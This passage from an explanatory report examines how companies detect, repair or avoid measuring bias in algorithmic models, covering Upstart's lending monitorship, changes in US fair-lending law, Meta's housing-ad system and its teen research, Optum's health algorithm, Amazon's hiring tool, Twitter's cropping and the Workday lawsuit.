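| Funders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Funders' yearly rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

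Upstart collects a fee for each loan, so either alternative would have raised its revenue at first. The funders would have borne the loss. Under Model 2, they would have earned 3.6% less in total on 3.7% more loans, a nontrivial drop of about 7% per loan. They could have taken their money elsewhere, so Upstart was protecting its supply of capital more than its immediate income.

These estimates probably make the alternatives look worse than they are, because they assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right. When the monitor checked the predictions against loans from 2017 and early 2018, it found that all three models had overestimated defaults. The estimates also leave out any profit from lending to rejected applicants, because nobody knows how many of them would have repaid.

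Model 2 was also about as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default. Most of its lost accuracy was therefore probably in predicting early repayment, which reduces investors' income but does not hurt the borrower. Model 4 missed more borrowers who would default but wrongly flagged fewer who would repay.

The monitor said it would likely have recommended Model 2. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended only that the company apply the same method to future versions.

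### What Upstart adopted and what it refused

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), the final report.

| Recommendation | Upstart's response |
|---|---|
| Test every model update for disparities, using the 0.90 line | Adopted |
| Search for alternatives whenever a gap is large enough | Adopted |
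| Reject alternatives that create or worsen large gaps for other groups | Adopted |
| Check variables for proxies and cap those that could reveal applicants aged 62 or older | Adopted |
| Adopt a fairer model if its accuracy is within the uncertainty interval | Refused |
| Use the most effective search method for every ratio below 0.90 | Planned to use adversarial debiasing only below 0.80, or if the model overestimated a group's risk |

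The adopted measures require Upstart to look for disparities and ways to reduce them. Of the recommendations, only the uncertainty interval could have required it to give up accuracy.

Upstart had promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time, but all three parties had agreed not to enforce the agreement in court. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the advocacy groups could only end the agreement and regain their right to sue for discrimination. The agreement also defined a recommendation as an alternative that would "maintain the Model’s predictiveness", so Upstart could argue that a less accurate model did not qualify.

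Suing would have been risky for the groups because they would have needed a judge to accept the monitor's standard, and the monitor conceded that a court might prefer Upstart's. The unpublished results would stay confidential even after the agreement ended, unless a court or regulator required disclosure. Upstart therefore lost little by refusing. Meta is in a weaker position under its settlement over harm to children, because the states can ask a judge to enforce it.

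Upstart volunteered its data to the monitor, but it might never have given access to one with the power to compel changes. The monitor suspected that many other companies would not have volunteered their data.

Upstart proposed a special purpose credit program as another way to help underserved applicants. Federal rules let lenders design such programs for disadvantaged groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. Upstart's program would have offered some applicants lower rates based on their neighborhoods, and each lender could have decided whether to take part. The monitor and the advocacy groups declined to work on it or endorse it, without judging its merits. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the dispute unresolved.

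### Lending law in 2025 and 2026

A lender that makes the same choice today faces different legal exposure. Suppose a fairer model would cost a hypothetical lender $400,000 a year in profit. If its lawyers estimate a 5% chance each year of a case that costs $20 million, the expected legal cost of keeping the old model is $1 million a year, so the fairer model is cheaper.

The federal government has since reduced that chance. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The order made a case by a federal agency much less likely, but it could not repeal the lending laws, so it left the possible penalty in a private lawsuit unchanged.

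In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went further. It deleted the disparate impact test from the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, and declared that the act does not recognize such claims. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on July 21. Private plaintiffs must now persuade a judge that the bureau has misread the law, and it is unclear whether judges will agree with the bureau, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

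If these changes cut the hypothetical lender's chance of a case from 5% to 1%, its expected penalty falls to $200,000, and keeping the old model becomes cheaper. The act also protects lenders that rely in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that leaves a disparity in place now may therefore escape federal damages for this period.

The same rule bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies for a special purpose credit program, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). That removes one way to narrow a gap without changing the main model. Upstart's proposal might still be allowed because it relied on neighborhoods.

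Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on October 29, 2026, as Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* and Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reported. The Legal Defense Fund, which signed the Upstart agreement, is among their lawyers. If the plaintiffs win, the risk of federal claims will rise again. Mortgage lenders have gained less from the rule because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate impact claims.

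Some states are moving the other way. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and set up testing and oversight of its AI models to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had failed to test them for disparate impact. The state said Earnest put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college as a variable. The payment was not much more than the $1.75 million that Upstart had agreed to spend on its monitor, so it is a mild deterrent by itself. But the settlement showed that a state can bring such a case after the federal government has withdrawn. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending, according to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination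 Protections* (2026).

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025. Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed against the rule in September 2026. According to the suit, state officials have said that the rule's provisions on automated decisions apply to lending. The bankers say the rule makes a home lender prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, whereas a plaintiff traditionally had to prove that one did. In a dispute like Upstart's, uncertainty about an alternative's accuracy would then count against the lender. The bankers also argue that the rule pushes lenders to consider race, which federal law forbids.

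If state enforcement raises the invented lender's chance of facing a case by two percentage points, the expected penalty rises to $600,000 and the fairer model is cheaper again. A national lender might also use the fairer model only in states that require it, much as Meta at first verified advertisers only where regulators insisted. Two applicants with identical records could then get different answers because they live in different states.

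## How other companies repaired, restricted or withdrew biased models

Upstart never agreed to give up accuracy for a fairer model, but other companies have repaired or withdrawn biased models, sometimes without a court order. The best-documented cases involve Meta's housing ads, a widely used health-care algorithm, an experimental hiring tool at Amazon and Twitter's photo cropping.

### Meta's housing ads

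A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Meta's models select who in that audience sees the ad, favoring users who seem likely to respond. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought ads with neutral targeting and found that Meta showed some of them, including housing ads, to audiences skewed by race or gender. Complaints about discrimination in Meta's advertising went back to 2016, according to Reuters (2022).

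The federal housing department charged Meta, then called Facebook, with discrimination in March 2019. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company and settled the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the legal maximum and about as much as its average profit per minute in 2025. The fine can hardly have influenced Meta. The larger threat was that the Justice Department would go ahead with the lawsuit unless Meta built a fairer system for delivering housing ads.

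Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. It first works out each group's share of all the ads that Meta recently showed to the eligible audience, then each group's share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose white users account for 60% of the eligible audience's ad views, Black users for 20%, Hispanic users for 15% and everyone else for 5%. If the shares for one apartment ad are 70%, 14%, 11% and 5%, the differences are 10, 6, 4 and 0 points. The variance is half their sum, or 10%, so Meta would have to shift one in ten of the ad's views from white users to Black and Hispanic users to match the eligible mix. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race much as Upstart's monitor did.

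The system shifts those views by raising the advertiser's bid for users whose group has seen too little of the ad and lowering it for others. In Meta's auctions, an ad's total value is the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality. If the apartment ad bids $10 for a click, has a 2% chance of getting one and earns a quality score worth 5 cents, its total value is 25 cents, and it loses to a shoe ad worth 28 cents. Raising the bid to $12.50 lifts the apartment ad to 30 cents, enough to win. The system uses a summary of the user and the latest variance to predict which change will help, and does not receive any individual's race or sex.

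Meta and the government agreed on targets in January 2023. These applied to housing ads that Meta showed more than 1,000 times, with slightly lower targets for ads shown at least 300 times:

| Variance | Share of ads that must meet it | Meta's result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
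| Estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that served as outside reviewer. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, but the government had to agree to the choice, and either side could take a dispute to the judge. Guidehouse recalculated every figure and matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point. But it used totals supplied by Meta, so the match confirms Meta's arithmetic more than its data. Guidehouse also tested Meta's methods on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning a user to a racial group.

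### What the repair did for users

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for a day each, with a $20 budget per ad, and labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. In the race tests, all 18 ads without the system had a variance above 10%, while all 18 with it were below 10% and 15 of those were below 5%. The tests probably overstate how well the system works, because the researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares and estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that the system had adjusted.

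The adjusted ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. Since the advertiser spends its $20 either way, Meta collects about the same amount. Most of the loss falls on landlords and apartment hunters. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, the system narrowed the gap between the two groups compared while showing the ad to fewer people in both.

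The targets allow this because they count views rather than people. If the eligible audience is evenly split by sex, an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by sex. The targets also give every ad equal weight, regardless of how many views it gets. Up to 19% of ads may exceed the 10% limit for race, and in a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the views. Meta could therefore meet the target while leaving most views unadjusted, though Imana and colleagues did not show that it did.

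They also split the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did with the same money. Meta would have to sort users by estimated race to do this itself, which could create another legal problem. But the result suggests that much of the lost reach came from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself. The settlement gave Meta no reason to find a design that was cheaper for advertisers, and Guidehouse received no data on costs.

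Meta has not said publicly who approved the settlement. Roy Austin Jr., its vice president of civil rights and a deputy general counsel, announced the new system, according to TipRanks. That suggests that lawyers played a large part in the decision.

The agreement expired on June 27, 2026, four years after a judge approved it, so Meta no longer has to meet the targets or pay a reviewer. Neither Meta nor the government appears to have said whether the system still runs at the same strength. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, was last updated in January 2025 and lists no review of data later than August 2024.

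The government's promise not to sue Meta over the same practices expired too. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact cases, so a state or a private group is now more likely to sue. Meta would save little by switching the system off, and would have trouble explaining to a judge why it had stopped using a remedy that worked.

### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

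Hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. One widely sold algorithm ranked patients by how much their care would cost in the coming year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined its scores for about 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had poorer access to care. The algorithm predicted these lower costs accurately, so it ranked Black patients as less in need than equally sick white patients.

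Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the program. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified, and would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had received equal scores.

The researchers then trained three models on the same data, each to predict something different, and compared the patients in each model's top 3%:

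| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, such as emergency visits | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A model that predicts illness instead of total cost is about a quarter less successful at identifying expensive patients. But a program like this saves money by preventing avoidable costs, and the two models are almost equally good at identifying patients who will have those. A model that predicts avoidable costs directly does better than both, and it selects 50% more Black patients than the model that predicts total cost. Upstart's fairer models were less accurate at predicting the right outcome, whereas the health algorithm was predicting total cost, which had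 never quite suited its purpose.

Obermeyer and his colleagues took their findings to the maker, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the maker then built a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The technical repair was cheap because the researchers worked unpaid and the maker needed no new kind of data.

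Their paper did not name the maker, but news reports identified it as Optum, which, like naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group. Optum said the cost score was only one of several factors meant to help choose patients. No law had required it to work with the researchers. After the paper appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth and told it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

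The 84% figure comes from a test on past records, not from hospitals that had adopted the new target. Neither the company nor the researchers appear to have published how many customers switched, or whether more Black patients then got into the programs. It is also not publicly known which executives decided what to sell. A customer may also want to keep the old score, for example to forecast its spending.

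### The hiring tool Amazon gave up on

Amazon's own staff discovered that its experimental hiring tool was biased against women, according to Jeffrey Dastin's Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which drew on interviews with five people familiar with the project. In 2014 Amazon set up a team to build models that would give job applicants one to five stars. The team trained them on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the team had noticed that the models did not rate applicants for software jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

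Engineers made the models neutral toward those terms but could not be sure the models would not find others. The models also favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. By the start of 2017 executives had lost hope in the project, and Amazon disbanded the team.

Amazon dropped its hiring models partly because they were biased and partly because they did not work. They often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and their results were close to random. Amazon lost the engineers' time but no revenue, and its recruiters could go on hiring as before. The project was secret, so no customer, journalist or regulator was pressing Amazon to stop, and nobody outside the company could test the models before or after it dropped them. A later team tried automated screening again, with more attention to diversity.

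Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". It did not elaborate, but it did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. The difference matters legally because a rejected applicant could sue if the tool had influenced a real decision, but would have little basis to sue if Amazon had only tested it.

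### Twitter's automatic crop

From 2018, Twitter used a model to crop large photos so that users could see more posts at a glance. The model, trained on records of where people look first in a picture, scored the points in each photo and centered the crop on the highest-scoring one. In September 2020, users posted long images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and the preview often showed only the white face. Twitter replied that it had tested the model for bias before launch and found none, but that it clearly had more work to do.

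In October Parag Agrawal, then its technology chief, and Dantley Davis, its design chief, promised to rely less on automatic cropping. Twitter's machine-learning ethics team tested the model more thoroughly on pairs of photos of celebrities. If the model had been even-handed, it would have chosen each group equally often. In *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the team's director, Rumman Chowdhury, published the departures from parity:

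| Comparison | Departure from parity |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 8%, in favor of women |
| White and Black people | 4%, in favor of white people |
| White and Black women | 7%, in favor of white women |
| White and Black men | 2%, in favor of white men |

These gaps are smaller than the viral examples suggested, but a small difference in score can determine who appears in the crop. If one face scores 0.51 and the other 0.49, the preview shows only the first. The engineers could have retrained the model, but Chowdhury concluded that people should decide how to crop their own photos. Twitter tested full-size previews in March 2021 and introduced them in its mobile apps in May.

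Twitter did not use the model to sell ads, and users disliked what it did, so the company gave up little by removing it. Twitter published no estimate of how the removal affected engagement. That August it released the model's code and offered prizes for finding further problems. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the model also favored faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

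Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and within days dismissed nearly the whole ethics team, in layoffs that cut about half the company's staff. Twitter had already removed its image-cropping model rather than rely on the team to monitor it, so the model did not return after the team left. But the layoffs left almost no one from the team to examine later models.

### When the model belongs to a vendor

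Amazon built its own hiring tool, but most employers license theirs from vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are trying to hold one such vendor, Workday, liable along with the employers. Workday sells personnel software with features that compare applicants with job openings. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after employers that used Workday had turned him down for more than 100 jobs.

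Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint against Workday in January 2024. That July, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, she rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent. According to the law firm Proskauer, she reasoned that employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. The federal agency that enforces job discrimination law had supported this theory, Mondaq reported.

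In June 2026, Judge Lin let the applicants sue Workday under California law even when they and the jobs were outside the state, because the company is based there. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by using proxies for disability, such as gaps in work history, to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says the claims are false and that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

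No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let applicants over 40 join a group claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported that on November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse wider classes that might include millions of people. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

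Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications fail anyway. Testing whether the features hurt older applicants would require comparing success rates by age, and the data in the case does not include age.

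Vendor liability could change whether anyone pays to repair a biased model. Suppose 500 employers use the same model, each expects $10,000 a year in legal costs from it, and a repair would cost $2 million. No employer would pay $2 million to save $10,000 a year, and none could change the vendor's model anyway. If the vendor bears the full $5 million a year, the repair pays for itself within five months. The vendor can try to shift the cost back to its customers by contract, but it must persuade them to accept the risk of a model they cannot inspect.

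### Does a company act unforced only when repair is cheap?

| Case | Who found the bias | Pressure to act | Cost of the repair | Measured afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's housing ads | Journalists, researchers and the government | Federal lawsuit | Engineering; advertisers paid more per person reached | Delivery closer to the eligible mix, but fewer people reached |
| Health algorithm | Outside researchers | Their findings, then a letter from regulators | Modest engineering; poorer forecasts of total cost | Bias down 84% on past records; nothing public on patients |
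| Amazon's hiring tool | Its own staff | None from outside | Several years of work on a tool that performed badly | Nothing public |
| Twitter's crop | Users | Public complaints | Little; photos took up more of the screen | No published follow-up on the change |

These cases fit the idea that companies act voluntarily mainly when the repair costs them little. Amazon, Twitter and the health algorithm's maker all acted before any court or regulator required it, and none had to give up much revenue. Meta acted after a federal charge and a lawsuit, while Upstart, which faced neither, resisted changing its model.

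But Twitter and the algorithm's maker were under pressure from bad publicity, actual or expected. Only Amazon acted without outside pressure, and its tool barely worked, so the company had little reason to keep it even if it had been fair. No company in the four cases voluntarily gave up a large, known profit.

Meta also voluntarily extended its system to ads for jobs and credit, where it had no agreed targets, which allows a more direct comparison. Imana and her colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label. Black users received 43% to 44% of its views when it was labeled a housing ad and 55% to 60% when it was labeled a job or credit ad, not far below the 60% to 65% they received without the system. The company and the technology were the same, so the enforceable targets are a plausible reason for the difference, but the test used only one ad, shown to three audiences.

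Publicity can be enough to get a biased model repaired when the repair also improves the product. In 2018 researchers publicly reported that software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ often misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women in photos. All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Raji and Buolamwini tested these versions in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, and overall accuracy had improved too. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, still misjudged the gender of 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. Those two companies may have been improving as well, but there was no earlier comparable test to show it.

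Four famous cases cannot show how often companies repair biased models, because each became public in an unusual way: through a federal lawsuit, a hospital that shared its data, a leak by employees, and a feature that any user could test at home. An expensive voluntary repair would be easy to miss. The costs of the repairs are also mostly guesses, because none of the four companies has published how its repair affected its profits.

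## How fear of liability shapes what a company measures and records

Amazon's engineers tested their hiring tool and learned that it was biased. If Amazon had relied on the tool anyway, a rejected applicant's lawyer could have used the test results to prove that the company knew about the bias. A test can reveal a harm in time to repair it, but it also creates evidence, and ignoring a warning can support a finding of bad faith.

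### When not testing looks cheaper

Suppose that nobody at the shop has noticed the fake discounts yet, and the analyst proposes a $100,000 check of the new model's offers. If the check finds misleading offers and the shop keeps the model, a court will learn that the shop knowingly cheated buyers. Assume this would raise the bill from $20 million to $60 million, while the chance of a case stays at 10% a year. If the shop repairs the model, it gives up the $5 million gain and avoids the penalty.

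The table compares ordinary law with a rule that treats a company that failed to test as if it had known. It assumes the offers are misleading.

| Choice | Yearly profit from the offers | Expected penalty, ordinary law | Result | Expected penalty, failure to test counts as knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $5 million | $2 million | +$3 million | $6 million | −$1 million |
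| Test, keep the model | $5 million | $6 million | −$1.1 million | $6 million | −$1.1 million |
| Test, repair the model | $0 | $0 | −$0.1 million | $0 | −$0.1 million |

The shop does best under ordinary law by not testing the model. Under the stricter rule, it does best by testing and repairing the model if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the offers are misleading. Below 10%, the expected saving doesn't cover the cost of the test.

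Lawmakers could instead fine companies for not testing. A regulator can catch nearly every offender by asking for the test report, so the fine doesn't have to be larger to make up for offenders who escape. A fine of just over $3.1 million a year would persuade the shop to test even if it were sure of finding the problem.

Ordinary law punishes some deliberate ignorance. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Lawyers call this willful blindness, and school districts accuse Snapchat's owner of it in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). The shop might be willfully blind if it canceled the analyst's check after hundreds of complaints about false prices, but it would have a better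 defense if it had never sorted its complaints by subject. The doctrine therefore gives companies some reason to avoid becoming suspicious.

### Running the test through lawyers

A company can reduce the risk that test results will be used against it in court by having its lawyers commission the test. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if they were made to get legal advice. The general counsel or an outside law firm hires the testers, and the contract states that the lawyers need the results to advise the company. The testers report only to the lawyers, who then tell executives what to change. American courts have accepted similar arrangements since *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which involved an accountant working for a law firm.

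The privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it. If a buyer sues the shop and obtains its price records, her own expert can count the fake discounts, but she has to suspect them first and pay for the count.

Companies can lose this protection when they would have commissioned the same work anyway. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its law firm direct an investigation by the security company Mandiant. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over the report. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for such work, and the bank had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. A company that routinely tests every new model would probably have the same difficulty protecting its test results.

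Secrecy also makes a test less useful. The engineers who must repair the model may never see the full report, because each disclosure weakens the company's claim to confidentiality. The company cannot cite the test in court as proof of its diligence while refusing to show it.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender can keep the results of a self-test confidential if it corrects any problems it finds. But the rule covers only tests that produce new information, such as sending people to pose as applicants. It excludes statistical analysis of the lender's existing loan files, which is the obvious way to test a lending model.

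Privilege also has an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. In Washington, D.C., the other side must show probable cause that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and then misused the advice. Judges there also apply the exception to other misconduct that undermines a fair trial. In a copyright case against Meta, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to apply the exception to a document because the plaintiffs had not argued that the alleged crime was still under way when the document was written.

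### Meta's lawyers and the research on teenagers

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court applied the exception to four internal Meta documents in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. The District of Columbia had sued Meta over harm to young users, and Meta had handed over the documents, then demanded them back as privileged. They contained messages from November 2022 to July 2023 in which Meta's researchers told one another what the company's lawyers wanted done with their work on teenagers. Meta was already facing other lawsuits over teenagers' mental health when the researchers wrote them.

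Williams wrote that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research to reduce Meta's potential liability. She found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed this advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had committed any misconduct. Meta called the discussions routine and appropriate, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026 and accused the company of "sleight of hand".

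Later that month, two California judges considered the same documents and ruled for Meta. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) describes the reasoning of one of them, federal magistrate judge Peter Kang.

| Document | What Williams saw in it | What Kang found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Advice to remove findings that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable | Talk of changing a study proposal, which staff did not do in the end |
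| 3 | Efforts by lawyers to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health | Talk of redesigning the study, with no instruction to destroy or alter evidence |
| 4 | Legal advice about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested edits and the slides changed, but Meta kept the earlier versions |

Kang reasoned that nobody had destroyed evidence if the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both survived. He ordered Meta to produce them and warned that his ruling would have no basis if they did not exist. In May he again kept lawyers' advice about a slide deck confidential but ordered Meta to produce the original deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

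Meta asked the D.C. Court of Appeals to overturn Williams's orders. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice supported Meta in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), arguing that under her reasoning, any advice on reducing legal risk could lose its protection. Lawyers routinely warn staff not to write "this is negligence", for instance, because one employee's loose wording can look like the company's conclusion. The groups also complained that Williams had refused to consider the employees' sworn statements, which Kang had taken into account.

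The appeals court rejected Meta's request on July 16, 2026. To win, Meta had to show that the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). That test is very demanding, so the court let her orders stand without settling which judge was right about privilege.

The business groups are right that a lawyer should be able to correct a researcher who overstates a result, but the California rulings leave a gap when a lawyer blocks a study altogether. The other California judge, in Los Angeles, held that advice about the direction of future research is privileged as long as nobody destroys or conceals evidence. Kang could protect the plaintiffs by ordering Meta to produce earlier drafts, but if a lawyer stops a study before anyone collects data, there are no findings to produce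 and the advice stays secret. A company that wants to avoid a damaging result therefore takes the least legal risk by stopping the research before it begins.

The study discussed in three of the documents, known as MYST, was completed. It appears to have come up at a 2026 trial in Los Angeles, where a young woman's lawyers argued that parental controls had not been enough to protect her. According to *JUDGEMENT DAY*, a newsletter from The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against Meta, the study supported their argument.

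### Project Mercury

Meta stopped another study after seeing its first results. In 2020 its researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen on Project Mercury, which measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week, these people "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta did not publish the findings.

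School districts suing Meta say that it buried a study's evidence of harm. They say Meta dismissed the results internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company, although a staff researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta’s Unsealed Internal Documents Prove Years of Deliberate Harm and Inaction* (2025), another employee asked whether keeping bad results quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies.

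Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the method was flawed. People who have read that Facebook makes users unhappy may report feeling better after quitting simply because they expect to. According to Legal Reader, Stone said that Meta had designed the study to overcome these expectation effects and had stopped it because a pilot showed that the design did not work.

If bad publicity had led participants to expect an improvement, the "media narrative" would have tainted the results. The two accounts differ only on whether Meta's managers believed this had happened or used it as an excuse, and the quoted remarks of two employees don't settle it.

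A much larger set of experiments, which outside academics ran with Meta before the 2020 American election, offers a partial check. The experiments had more than 35,000 participants, according to Northeastern University. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. The longer break improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Reason (2025) reported that the effect, averaged over the separate measures, was comparable to 3.8% of people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

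The direction matches Mercury's, so the pilot's result is less likely to be entirely false. But a study would need about 4,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.060. If Mercury's pilot was much smaller and still found a clear improvement, expectations or chance could easily explain part of it, as Meta says. The larger experiments did not eliminate the effect of expectations either, since participants knew how long they had stayed away.

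A flawed pilot is usually a reason to design a better study, and Meta could afford one. Meta could also shelve an unwelcome result from Mercury, which it could not do in the election experiments because the academics had the final say over what they published. The school districts allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. That answer may have been honest if managers thought the pilot was worthless, but they had also canceled the work that might have produced a better answer.

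### Cleaning the search results

Meta measured scam ads, but some of its staff worked to reduce the number that regulators saw. In Japan, they repeated regulators' searches of the public ad library and deleted the scams they found. They based the searches on the keywords and celebrity names that people there used to find scam ads, according to Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). In one week near the end of this effort, they found fewer than 100 scam ads, and none in the last four days.

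Staff described their target as the "prevalence perception" of scams. They wanted bad ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". To repeat the method abroad, they listed likely search terms for each country.

Suppose a country's users see 50,000 different scam ads, and regulators' usual searches return 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the regulators will find none and think the problem is solved, but users can still see 99% of the scams.

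Meta also changed the library. Searches now showed only active ads by default, which hid scams that Meta had already blocked. Every new search also triggered another fraud check on the ads it returned, which protected users, but only from ads that somebody had searched for. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the cleanup "regulatory theater". Managers considered removing keyword search but decided against it because they feared regulators' reaction.

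Regulators could avoid the problem by randomly sampling the ads people saw instead of searching for words that Meta can guess, but they would need Meta's data on views.

### New York City's missing audits

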